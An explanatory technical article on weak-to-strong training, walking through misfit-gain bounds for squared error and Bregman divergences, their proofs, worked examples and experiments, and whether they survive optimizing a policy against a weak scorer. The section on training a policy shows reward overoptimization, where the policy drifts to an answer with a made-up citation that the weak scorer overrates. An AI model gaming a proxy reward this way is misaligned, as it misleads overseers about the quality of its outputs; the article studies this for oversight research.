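# Misfit bounds for weak-to-strong training, and whether they survive optimization against the weak model's score

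## Learning from a weak model's labels and optimizing its scores

Weak-to-strong training fits a more capable machine-learning model to labels from a less capable one, called the weak model. The fitted model is called the student. Researchers study this mainly because they expect a similar problem with humans in the weak model's place, since people may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot properly check. The student is often more accurate than the weak model.

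Developers can also use a weak model as a grader. The strong model produces outputs, the weak model scores them, and training pushes the strong model towards outputs that score higher. The outputs being scored therefore change as the strong model learns, whereas a labelled dataset is fixed before training starts.

Theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a student trained on a weak model's labels improves on the weak model by at least as much as the two disagree. A similar result for a student trained to optimize the weak model's scores would be very useful, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the right answers.

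### The experiments of 2023

Weak-to-strong training in its present form goes back to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute. The team fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label examples it had not trained on. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. Separately, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels to set a performance ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling that the student closes. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5.

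On 22 language-classification datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students recovered close to 0% of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Students there usually recovered around 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

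The last task, reward modeling, is also an instance of learning from labels. Burns and colleagues trained a scorer on weak labels and measured its accuracy on a fixed test set. Developers build a reward model so that they can train another model against its scores, but Burns and colleagues acknowledged that they did not take that step. They listed whether a policy could safely optimize such a scorer as an open problem.

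Later work on weak-to-strong reward models follows the same pattern. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for instance, the student is again a reward model trained on a weaker one's preferences. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent a week tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23, after which a team of Claude agents found methods that reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method carried over to mathematics (0.94) and partly to coding (0.47), but gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training. All of these figures measure predictions on held-out examples, with no policy optimized against the scorer.

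Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Complete agreement would mean a PGR of zero, since the student would then have exactly the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, especially where the supervisor was wrong, even though they were trained only to copy. Adding a loss term that favoured the student's own confident predictions reduced agreement further, again mostly on the supervisor's mistakes. For the widest gap between models, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the team instead put the weak label in each prompt, which made copying trivial, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The explanation theorists now give, in the wording of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), is that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

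Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) concluded from these experiments that a student's gain scales with its disagreement with its supervisor, and set out to prove it in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their conclusion somewhat overstates the data. On chess, larger students disagreed more with a given supervisor but recovered a smaller share of the gap. This doesn't flatly contradict the claim, because the gap itself widens as the student grows, but it does show that improvement can't be inferred directly from disagreement. A student can also disagree with its supervisor by making new errors, a possibility the theorems' assumptions are there to exclude.

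### Error, misfit and prediction gain

To define the terms, suppose a question has four answers that occur equally often, and each receives a score out of ten.

| Answer | Target (g) | Weak model (w) | Student (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, brief | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| B: correct, long-winded | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| C: wrong, brief | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D: wrong, with a made-up citation | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The *target* is the true function that training should recover. Here it assigns 10 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. The weak model's scores roughly track correctness, but it scores D highest because of the citation. A model's *error* is its average squared distance from the target, which for the weak model is (4 + 16 + 1 + 81)/4 = 25.5.

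The student's scores depend on its *function class*, the set of functions that training could produce. Charikar and colleagues have in mind a large network in which training adjusts only the final linear layer, so the class contains every linear function of the network's internal features. In the four-answer case, suppose those features encode only whether an answer is correct. The student can then give correct answers one score and wrong answers another, but it must score A the same as B, and C the same as D.

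This class is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For example, if one function gives 8 to correct answers and 2 to wrong ones, and another gives 6 and 4, their equally weighted average gives 7 and 3 and is also in the class. A class containing only the first two functions would not be convex, because it would lack their average. The case is also *realizable*, meaning that the student could choose the target function, which gives 10 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. The case would not be realizable if the target also rewarded brevity.

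Fitting the student to the weak labels means finding the member of the class closest to w. This member is the *projection* of w onto the class, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. With squared error, the projection assigns each correct answer 7, the average of 8 and 6, and each wrong answer 5, the average of 1 and 9, as shown in the last column.

*Misfit* is the average disagreement between student and weak model, measured in the training loss. Here it is (1 + 1 + 16 + 16)/4, or 8.5. The student's own error against the target is (9 + 9 + 25 + 25)/4, or 17. Its *prediction gain*, the weak model's error minus its own, is therefore 25.5 − 17, which is also 8.5. Charikar and colleagues proved that, for a convex class that contains the target, the gain is never smaller than the misfit. Unlike the gain, the misfit can be computed without the target column, which makes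 the result attractive to anyone who lacks correct labels.

The student in this example is still a mediocre judge, since it scores a wrong answer 5 out of 10. It avoided the weak model's bias toward citations only because it could not represent that bias. A student that also had features for length and citations could have matched all four weak scores exactly, in which case misfit and gain would both have been zero.

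### Training a policy to raise the score

The grading procedure is familiar from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes how developers first train a model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human preferences, and then optimize the first model by sampling its outputs and rating them with the reward model. The model being optimized is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to every possible output for any prompt. The *reference policy* is the policy before it is optimized against a reward.

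*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk in this procedure. Developers cannot compute the true reward, so they raise a proxy they can compute and hope the true reward rises with it. Here, the proxy is a weak scorer, w, and the true reward is the target, g. The *true value* of a policy is the average of g over its outputs. A reference policy that gives the four answers above equally often has a true value of 5 and an average weak score of 6.

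Without a constraint, a policy that maximizes the weak score would give answer D every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over outputs drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on direction. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) uses a two-outcome formula for classifiers. Under that formula, the divergence of a 50% prediction from a 90% one is 0.51, while that of the 90% prediction from the 50% one is 0.37.

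*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL divergence as a penalty on raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. If a policy always gives answer D, the penalty is log 4, about 1.4, when the reference policy gave D one time in four, and log 1000, about 6.9, when it gave D one time in a thousand.

Training then maximizes the average weak score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. This problem has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem:

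new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(λ·w(y)) / Z

Here λ = 1/β is the *selection strength*, and Z normalizes the probabilities to sum to one. At λ = 0 the policy is unchanged, and as λ grows it concentrates on the outputs the weak scorer rates highest.

In the four-answer case, a little selection helps. At λ = 0.2, the average weak score rises from 6 to 7.4 and the true value from 5 to 5.3, because the weak scorer generally gives higher scores to correct answers. With more selection, the weak score keeps rising but the true value falls, reaching 8.6 and 2.9 at λ = 1, and 8.9 and 1.2 at λ = 2. Researchers call this rise and fall in true value reward overoptimization.

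The weak scorer stayed the same, but the mix of outputs it scored changed. Its error was 25.5 over the original mix and is about 72 over the outputs of the policy at λ = 2, 88% of which are answer D. Razin and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed collection of outputs can mislead, because during training the model scores only what the current policy produces.

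Prediction gain and true value are thus different quantities. Prediction gain measures how much closer one predictor is to the target than another over a stated set of inputs. True value measures the quality of the policy's outputs, which are not predictions. In the example, the student obtained a prediction gain of 8.5 from the weak scores, while the policy at λ = 2 lost 3.8 points of true value using the same scores.

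The theorem about students does not by itself establish anything about policies. A policy produces outputs and the scorer produces grades, so it is not obvious how to define the misfit between them. It could be the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference, or the gap between the weak scores and a stronger model's own estimates, averaged over the outputs the new policy favours. The question is whether any such measure still guarantees a minimum improvement, now measured in true value, once a policy has picked its outputs for their high weak scores.

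## The misfit inequality for squared error

Charikar and colleagues published a proof of the result about students for squared error in 2024, along with a version for imperfect students and a set of experiments. Whether the result extends to policies depends on what the proof uses, and the proof is short enough to follow line by line.

### The statement

The paper assumes that pretraining fixes a network's features and that fine-tuning only picks a simple function of them. The strong model's advantage therefore comes from better pretrained features. The paper compares this to learning Italian, which is easier for someone who already knows Spanish and French.

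Write E[...] for the average over inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. The quantities from the four-answer example are then:

weak error = E[(w − g)²]

student error = E[(s − g)²]

misfit = E[(s − w)²]

Theorem 1 assumes that the student's class is convex, that the class contains the target, and that the student is the member of the class with the lowest misfit. Under those conditions:

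student error ≤ weak error − misfit

Equivalently, the prediction gain is at least the misfit.

The inequality holds for any weak model, even one that is badly trained or returns random numbers. The theorem requires the set of functions to be convex, but the individual functions don't have to be.

### The proof

Start by writing g − w as (g − s) + (s − w). Squaring and averaging gives

E[(g − w)²] = E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]

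The left side is the weak error. On the right are the student error, the misfit, and twice a quantity usually called the *cross term*, E[(g − s)(s − w)]. Rearranged, the equation becomes

gain = misfit + 2 × cross term

This identity follows from algebra and holds for any three functions. The assumptions are needed only to show that the cross term is nonnegative, which implies the theorem.

To find the sign, take a small step from the student towards the target. For a number t between 0 and 1, let

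s_t = s + t(g − s)

At t = 0 this is the student and at t = 1 it is the target. In between, it is a weighted average of the two. Both belong to the class, and the class is convex, so s_t belongs to it as well. But the student is the closest member of the class to the weak model, so s_t can't be any closer. Its squared distance from the weak model is

E[(s_t − w)²] = E[(s − w)²] + 2t × cross term + t² × student error

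Since this is at least E[(s − w)²], the last two terms must add up to zero or more. Dividing them by t gives

2 × cross term + t × student error ≥ 0

This has to hold for every t above zero, however small, and the second term vanishes as t shrinks, so the cross term can't be negative. Suppose it were −1, with a student error of 4. At t = 0.1 the left side would be −2 + 0.4 = −1.6, so moving the student a tenth of the way to the target would bring it closer to the weak labels. Training would then have failed to find the function closest to those labels.

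The argument works only if the step is small. Taking the full step to the target (t = 1) shows only that the weak model's error is at least as large as the misfit, which doesn't establish whether the student improved on the weak model.

Geometrically, the three functions are the corners of a triangle, and the angle at the student is at least a right angle. The squared length of the side from the weak model to the target is therefore at least the sum of the squared lengths of the other two sides. Charikar and colleagues take the result from Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) and prove the form they need.

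Realizability means that the target is in the student's class, and convexity means that every point on the line segment from the student to the target is in the class too. Because the student exactly minimizes the misfit over the class, moving along that segment cannot reduce the misfit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) proves a related bound without convexity, but with an extra term. Convexity fixes the sign of that term, so the bound recovers the inequality above when the class is convex.

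### When the gain exceeds the misfit

For example, suppose two inputs are equally likely and the target is 1 on both. The weak model gives 3 on one and 1 on the other, so its error is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If the student must give the same answer to both inputs, the answer closest to the weak model's is 2. The student's error and misfit are then both 1. The gain is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the misfit.

If we cap the constants at 1.5, the class is still convex and still contains the target, but it no longer contains 2, so the student predicts 1.5 instead.

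| Student's class | Student's answer | Student error | Misfit | Cross term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any constant | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constants up to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

With the cap, the gain exceeds the misfit by 0.5, which is twice the cross term. The cap rules out only wrong answers, so it adds correct information about the target, and the misfit understates the resulting gain.

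The two classes differ in which directions the student can move. Without the cap, it can step from 2 down to 1.9, towards the target, or up to 2.1, away from it. Because neither step reduces the misfit, the downward step shows that the cross term is not negative and the upward step shows that it is not positive, so it must be zero. With the cap, the student at 1.5 can only move down, so the cross term can be positive.

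A class in which every step can be reversed like this is a *linear subspace*, meaning that it contains all sums and multiples of its members. For such classes, the gain equals the misfit exactly. *Accuracy Is Not Value* derives the equality by splitting the weak model's error into a part that the student's class can represent and a part that it can't. In the uncapped example, the weak model's errors on the two inputs are (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1), a constant that the student inherits in full, and (1, −1), which no constant can reproduce. The average square of each part is 1, so the student keeps half of the weak model's squared error and loses the other half, which is the misfit.

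Charikar and colleagues summarize their result as a gain approximately equal to the misfit, but in their theorem, and in Mulgund and Pabbaraju's restatement of it, the misfit is a lower bound on the gain. The summary is accurate for the case they had most in mind, a student that trains only its last layer. Linear functions of a fixed set of features form a subspace, so this student's gain should equal its misfit. A student whose weights must stay below some maximum size has a convex class that is not a subspace, and it could gain more than its misfit.

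They also remark that, under these assumptions, any misfit is "in the correct direction". This is true on average, but not necessarily for each input. In the uncapped example, the weak model correctly predicted 1 on the second input, but the student predicted 2. The squared error there rose from 0 to 1, while the squared error on the first input fell from 4 to 1. The theorem guarantees a net improvement only when each input counts as often as it did in training.

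### Imperfect features and finite samples

In practice, the student's class is unlikely to contain the target exactly, and the student sees a limited number of weak labels. Theorem 2 allows for both. Let ε be the squared error of the function in the class closest to the target, so ε is zero if the class contains the target.

The proof applies Theorem 1 to this best function, which does belong to the class, and then works out the cost of having used it in place of the real target. The substitution affects both the weak error and the student error. Distances obey the triangle inequality but squared distances don't, so correcting for it brings in square roots. If d is the squared distance between the student and the best function in the class, then

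student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2ε + 2√(ε × weak error) + 2√(ε × d)

The square roots make the correction large even when ε is small. With a weak error of 1, an ε of 0.01 and a d of 0.49, the three extra terms are 0.02, 0.2 and 0.14, which add up to 0.36. So a class that misses the target by only 1% of the weak error may need a misfit above 0.36 before the theorem guarantees any improvement. This is a worst case, and the actual loss could be much smaller.

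Limited data adds two more terms. If the student fits n weak labels drawn at random, and all the functions involved have bounded outputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds with additional errors of order (C/n)^(1/4) and (log(1/δ)/n)^(1/4), where C measures the complexity of the class. The fourth root appears because the argument takes a square root twice. A student fitted to n examples has a misfit within roughly √(C/n) of the lowest possible. This limits its squared distance from the ideal student, and a second square root gives the distance itself. Halving these terms takes sixteen times as many labels. Charikar and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem shows that the errors vanish with enough data but can't be used to calculate how much is enough.

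Theorem 2 still assumes that training finds the best fit to the labels it has. Many training methods are designed not to, for instance by penalizing large weights. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a minimal example in which the learning rule halves every label. If the target is 1 and the weak model also answers 1, the student answers 0.5. Its misfit is 0.25, but its error is 0.25 higher than the weak model's, even though the correct answer was available to it. If the weak model answers 2 instead, the student answers 1, which is correct.

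### The experiments

In their 2024 experiments, Charikar and colleagues compared the gain with the misfit directly, on tasks where the true labels are available. For the synthetic tasks, a randomly initialized five-layer network turned 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each task's true labels were a random linear function of those features.

In one version, they made the two models' features by pretraining an eight-layer network for the student and a two-layer network for the weak model, using 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. In another, they copied the true network and added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the weak model. They also ran a realizable version in which the student had the true features.

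For each of 100 new tasks, the team fitted the weak model's last layer to 2,000 correctly labelled examples, used the weak model to label 2,000 fresh examples, and fitted the student's last layer to those labels. They then estimated both models' errors and the misfit on another fresh sample. In all three versions, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit.

In the realizable version, the class is a subspace, so the gain must equal the misfit if the optimizer finds the closest fit, and the plot mainly confirms that it did. The other versions are more informative because the gain could have been much smaller than the misfit. It wasn't, which suggests that the student's features came close to expressing the target.

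The team then predicted molecular properties using three datasets from the *MoleculeNet* (2017) collection. ESOL gives the solubility of 1,128 compounds in water. FreeSolv gives the energy change when small molecules dissolve in water. Lipop, short for lipophilicity, gives how 4,200 compounds divide between octanol and water, which affects how well a drug crosses membranes.

The student's features came from MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. Charikar and colleagues pretrained the weak models, two-layer transformers of various widths, for only 2 epochs. They again trained only a linear last layer, and they report that the misfit accurately characterized the gain.

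They found largely the same pattern when scoring essays by school pupils learning English and when rating French reviews of public services. It also held in synthetic runs where they put a nonlinear function after the last layer, which makes the class nonconvex, so the theorem doesn't cover it. These experiments were all small. The largest student, a French language model, had 335 million parameters, and the synthetic runs took under two hours on a laptop.

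### Choosing among weak models

Charikar and colleagues also propose using the inequality to choose which student to deploy when a developer has trained several, each on a different weak model's labels. The theorem bounds each student's error by its weak model's error minus the misfit, so the developer would pick the student for which this difference is smallest. The paper's results on Lipop, averaged over three data splits, were as follows.

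| Width of weak model | Weak error − misfit | Student's true error | Excess over the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The rule picks the weak model of width 96, which produced the best student. Its ranking of the remaining models is only roughly right, but the differences among them are small compared with the variation between splits.

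The last column, calculated here from the other two, fits the theory less well. If Theorem 1 applied exactly, no entry in it could be positive, but all eight are, meaning that every student gained less than its misfit.

The discrepancy is much larger on the other two datasets. On ESOL, the weak error minus the misfit is negative for four of the eight weak models, although a student's squared error cannot be negative. The rule still selected the best student on ESOL, but on FreeSolv it selected one with an error of 5.00 when another had 3.84. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the negative values mean the error terms in Theorem 2 are not negligible. A shortage of data is a plausible cause, at least for ESOL, where the student had to fit a layer with 768 inputs using at most about a thousand molecules.

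A more basic limitation is that the rule requires the weak model's error. Measuring that error takes correct labels, and anyone who has them can measure the students' errors directly. The rule would save effort only if the weak models' errors were already known.

A larger misfit can come with a less accurate student. In the two-input example, if the weak model answers 6 and 0 instead of 3 and 1, the closest constant is 3, and the misfit and the gain are both 9, compared with 1 before. The gain is larger because the weak model is worse. Its error is 13, which leaves the student with an error of 4, compared with 1 before. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves a general version of this point for linear students. Even when the target is known to lie in the student's class, so that every gain can be computed from unlabelled data, that data may not determine how much weight to give each of several weak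 models. Charikar and colleagues raise the question of how to obtain weak models that have large misfits with the student, and the same point is a reason for caution about that aim.

### Swapping the two models

Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles in their 2024 experiments, so that the eight-layer network supplied the labels and the two-layer network learned from them. In the version with noisy copies, the copy with less noise became the teacher. The student lost about as much accuracy as its misfit, whereas in the earlier plots it had gained about that much.

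If the teacher is good enough, its labels w are almost equal to the truth g. The student's disagreement with the teacher is then almost equal to the student's error. Since the teacher has almost no error, this disagreement is also roughly how much worse the student is than the teacher.

Changing only the target in the two-input example can reproduce the reversal, while the weak model's answers stay at 3 and 1 and the student's at 2 and 2.

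| Target | Weak error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The misfit is 1 in every row because it doesn't depend on the target. The rows differ in which model is responsible for the disagreement. When the target is constant, the difference between the weak model's two answers is an error, which the student correctly removes. When the target is 3 and 1, the difference is real, but the student can't represent it. Theorem 1 covers only the top row, the only one whose target is in the student's class.

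For a class that is a subspace, *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives the gain as the weak error that the student filters out, minus the smallest error that any function in the student's class can achieve. Under realizability that smallest error is zero, so the gain equals the misfit. With a perfect teacher there is no weak error to filter out, so the gain is minus the misfit. Real cases fall in between, which may partly explain why students of the wider weak models tended to exceed the bound by more on Lipop. The better the teacher, the more of the disagreement comes from the limits of the student's class.

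The same amount of disagreement can therefore come with an improvement, no change or a loss. Inferring an improvement from it requires assuming realizability, and someone with only the two models' outputs can't check that assumption.

In a last variation, Charikar and colleagues kept the eight-layer network as the student and the two-layer network as its teacher, but cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, and the students again lost accuracy where those in the original experiment had gained it. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features rather than to its size. An experimenter who assumed that the larger network was the stronger one, and who had no true labels, would have mistaken each student's loss of accuracy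 for a gain of about the same amount.

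## The inequality for cross-entropy and other losses

Squared error suits predictions such as a score out of ten or a solubility. Classifiers usually output probabilities, and developers train them with *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, averaged over examples. Burns and colleagues trained their students this way. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (ICML 2025) extended the misfit inequality to cross-entropy and many other losses. Their version still requires convexity and realizability, and standard classifiers don't satisfy the convexity assumption. It also applies to a different training objective from the usual one.

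### Bregman divergences

Take a smooth function ψ whose graph curves upwards everywhere, such as x², and draw the tangent to the graph at a point y. Everywhere else the graph lies above this line. The *Bregman divergence* D(x, y) is the height of the gap at x:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

Here ψ′(y) is the slope of the graph at y, and ψ is called the generator. The divergence is zero when x = y and positive otherwise.

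With ψ(x) = x², the tangent at 2 is the line 4x − 4. At x = 5, the graph is at 25 and the line is at 16, so the gap is 9, which is (5 − 2)². In general, the gap at x between the graph and its tangent at y is x² − y² − 2y(x − y) = (x − y)², the squared error.

For the probability p of a "yes" answer, the generator is the negative entropy, ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its slope is log(p/(1 − p)), the *log-odds* of p. Substituting these and collecting terms gives

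D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the KL divergence. The picture also explains why the KL divergence depends on direction. The negative entropy is a bowl that is flat at 0.5 and steep near 0 and 1. The tangent at 0.5 is horizontal, and at 0.9 the bowl is 0.37 above it. The tangent at 0.9 has a slope of 2.2, and at 0.5 the bowl is 0.51 above it.

Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the first argument. When the first argument is the target distribution, this entropy is the same for every model, so a gain in cross-entropy equals the gain in KL divergence.

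Other generators give other losses. For example, −log x gives the Itakura–Saito divergence, x/y − log(x/y) − 1, which depends only on the ratio x/y, so predicting 20 when the answer is 10 is as bad as predicting 2 when the answer is 1. The share of wrong answers is not a Bregman divergence, so the theorems don't cover accuracy.

### The general inequality

Any three points satisfy an identity called the generalized law of cosines. Applied to the target, student and weak model and averaged over inputs, it reads

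E[D(g, w)] = E[D(g, s)] + E[D(s, w)] + E[(g − s)(ψ′(s) − ψ′(w))]

The first three terms are the weak error, the student error and the misfit. The last is the cross term. For squared error, it is 2E[(g − s)(s − w)], as before. For KL, it multiplies a difference in probabilities by a difference in log-odds.

The cross term is nonnegative when the class is closed and convex, g belongs to it, and s is the member with the smallest E[D(s, w)]. This is the generalized Pythagorean inequality, which Mulgund and Pabbaraju take as known. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, found the same bound independently and proved it with the small-step argument familiar from squared error. The one new step is to show that when the student moves a fraction t of the way to the target, the divergence between its old and new positions is only of order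 t². This holds because the divergence is the gap between a curve and its tangent near the point where they touch.

In practice, training only gets close to the minimum. Theorem 4.1 of Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore allows for a tolerance. For any ε above zero there is a δ such that every student whose misfit is within δ of the lowest possible satisfies

student error ≤ weak error − misfit + ε

The theorem also assumes *sequential consistency*, meaning that if D(x, y) shrinks to zero for a fixed y, then x approaches y. Without this assumption, a student could have almost the lowest misfit and still be far from the projection. KL satisfies it by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by the square root of their KL divergence. The theorem doesn't give a value for δ, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

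Corollary 4.2 applies the result to classification. Write CE(g, s) for the cross-entropy with the target in the first place. For a student that exactly minimizes the misfit,

E[CE(g, s)] ≤ E[CE(g, w)] − E[KL(s ‖ w)]

The target here is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which suits questions whose answer is uncertain given the input. If every question has a definite answer, the target is always 0 or 1. A standard classifier can approach those values but never output them, so realizability can hold only approximately.

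### The direction of the KL divergence

Ordinary training minimizes cross-entropy with the weak label as the first argument, which amounts to minimizing KL(w ‖ s), the forward KL. The corollary requires the student to minimize KL(s ‖ w), the reverse KL. (The KL penalty in RLHF also puts the trained policy first.) The law of cosines requires the student to come first in the misfit when the target comes first in both error terms.

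For example, suppose two inputs are equally likely and the target probability is 0.5 on both. The weak model gives 0.9 on the first and 0.5 on the second, and the student must give the same probability to both. The reverse KL is lowest when the student's log odds equal the average of the weak model's log odds. The weak model's odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, with logarithms 2.2 and 0. Their average is 1.1, which corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

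The weak error is 0.2554 and the student's error is 0.1438, so the gain is 0.1116. The misfit is the average of 0.0923 on the first input and 0.1308 on the second, which is also 0.1116. The gain equals the misfit because the student could have moved either up or down from 0.75, so the cross term is zero.

The forward KL is lowest at 0.7, the average of the two probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* gives the general rule that the best constant is the average of the labels when the student is the second argument of the divergence. If the student is the first argument, the best constant is the point where ψ′ equals the average of its values at the labels, which for KL means averaging the log-odds.

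The table compares both kinds of training for this target and for a target of 0.9 on both inputs. The error always takes the target as its first argument.

| Target | Training loss | Student | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reverse KL | 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| 0.9 | Reverse KL | 0.75 | 0.072 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
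| 0.9 | Forward KL | 0.70 | 0.116 | 0.068 | 0.102 |

In the last row the gain is smaller than the misfit, even though the class is convex and contains the target. So a developer who used ordinary training and took the misfit as a guaranteed gain would have overestimated the gain. With reverse KL, the gain is 0.112 for any constant target.

Despite this guarantee, reverse KL can give a less accurate student than ordinary training. It averages log-odds, which gives extra weight to the weak model's confident label, here the 0.9. This makes the student more accurate when that label is right, as in the lower half of the table, but less accurate when it is wrong, as with the target of 0.5.

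Yao and colleagues explain why their proof doesn't carry over to forward KL. If the student becomes the second argument of the divergence, the matching law of cosines puts the target second as well, and the target then enters the cross term through its log-odds. Log-odds don't change in proportion to probability, so the sign of the cross term for a small step in probability towards the target no longer determines its sign for the full distance. Some of the same researchers had earlier obtained a guarantee for forward KL by adding an assumption about the models' confidence (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). That guarantee is for regression, with each model's outputs rescaled to form one probability distribution over all inputs.

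### Logistic heads and mixtures

Charikar and colleagues had in mind students that train only a final linear layer, which gives a convex class. A classifier's last layer, called a *logistic head*, computes log-odds as a linear function of the features and then converts them to a probability. The conversion makes the class non-convex.

Yao and colleagues present their theorem as covering students that train only the last linear layer, but for ordinary classifiers this overlooks the conversion to probabilities. Averaging the probabilities from two heads can give a result outside the class of functions that a single head can produce. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. One head gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whose log-odds are −2.2, 0 and 2.2. Another gives 0.1 every time. Their average is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with log-odds of about −2.2, −0.85 and 0. These are not evenly spaced,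 as a single head's log-odds would have to be.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju repair the problem by enlarging the class. Their student has k logistic heads on the same features and outputs a weighted average of their probabilities, and training adjusts both the heads and the weights. If k could be as large as needed, the class would contain all averages and the corollary would apply directly. That could take one more head than there are possible inputs. Theorem 4.3 shows what a limited k costs:

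student error ≤ weak error − misfit + an error of order √(c/k)

where c is the number of classes. The target must still be something that a single head can express. The theorem also requires that the heads' probabilities don't get too close to zero, which developers can enforce by penalizing large weights.

The proof draws k heads at random, using their weights in the ideal mixture as probabilities. The unweighted average of these heads equals the ideal mixture in expectation, and its variance shrinks as 1/k. At least one draw must have misfit no greater than the expected misfit, so some k-head mixture has misfit within order c/k of the ideal mixture's. The Pythagorean inequality then puts the trained student within order c/k of the ideal student in KL. The last step uses Pinsker's inequality to turn this into a bound on the difference in test loss, which introduces the square root.

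Suppose there are two classes and every head's probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9. With k = 100 heads, the main error term in the proof is about 2.2, while guessing 50% on every question gives a cross-entropy of only 0.69. Getting the term down to 0.1 would take about 50,000 heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that their experimental results are much tighter than the theorem suggests, and they ask whether the proof could be improved. The current theorem establishes that the error disappears as k grows, but it gives no useful guarantee at the sizes they tested.

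Mixing also makes training harder. Ordinary cross-entropy on a single logistic head is convex, so an optimizer can reliably find the best fit. The reverse KL for a mixture is not convex, so finding the best fit is not guaranteed, but the theorem assumes that training gets close to it.

Logistic heads do have a guarantee under ordinary training, but for a different measure of error. Their log-odds are linear in the features, so the class is convex if we average log-odds instead of probabilities. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that any Bregman divergence can be rewritten with its two arguments swapped and each replaced by its slope. Applying the Pythagorean inequality to this rewritten form gives, for a single head trained with forward KL on a realizable target,

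E[KL(s ‖ g)] ≤ E[KL(w ‖ g)] − E[KL(w ‖ s)]

In the last row of the table, this reversed error falls from 0.255 to 0.154, a gain of 0.102, which matches the misfit. But the target is now the second argument, so when it is 0 or 1, as for a question with a definite answer, the reversed error is infinite for any model that isn't certain. Test sets normally consist of such questions, so this version is of little practical use.

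### Experiments with mixed heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first adapted Charikar and colleagues' synthetic setup to classification, with an eight-layer student and a two-layer weak model. They used 100 mixed heads and tasks with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. The gain was close to the misfit in all four cases, though the match was noisier at 100 classes, as the √(c/k) term would suggest.

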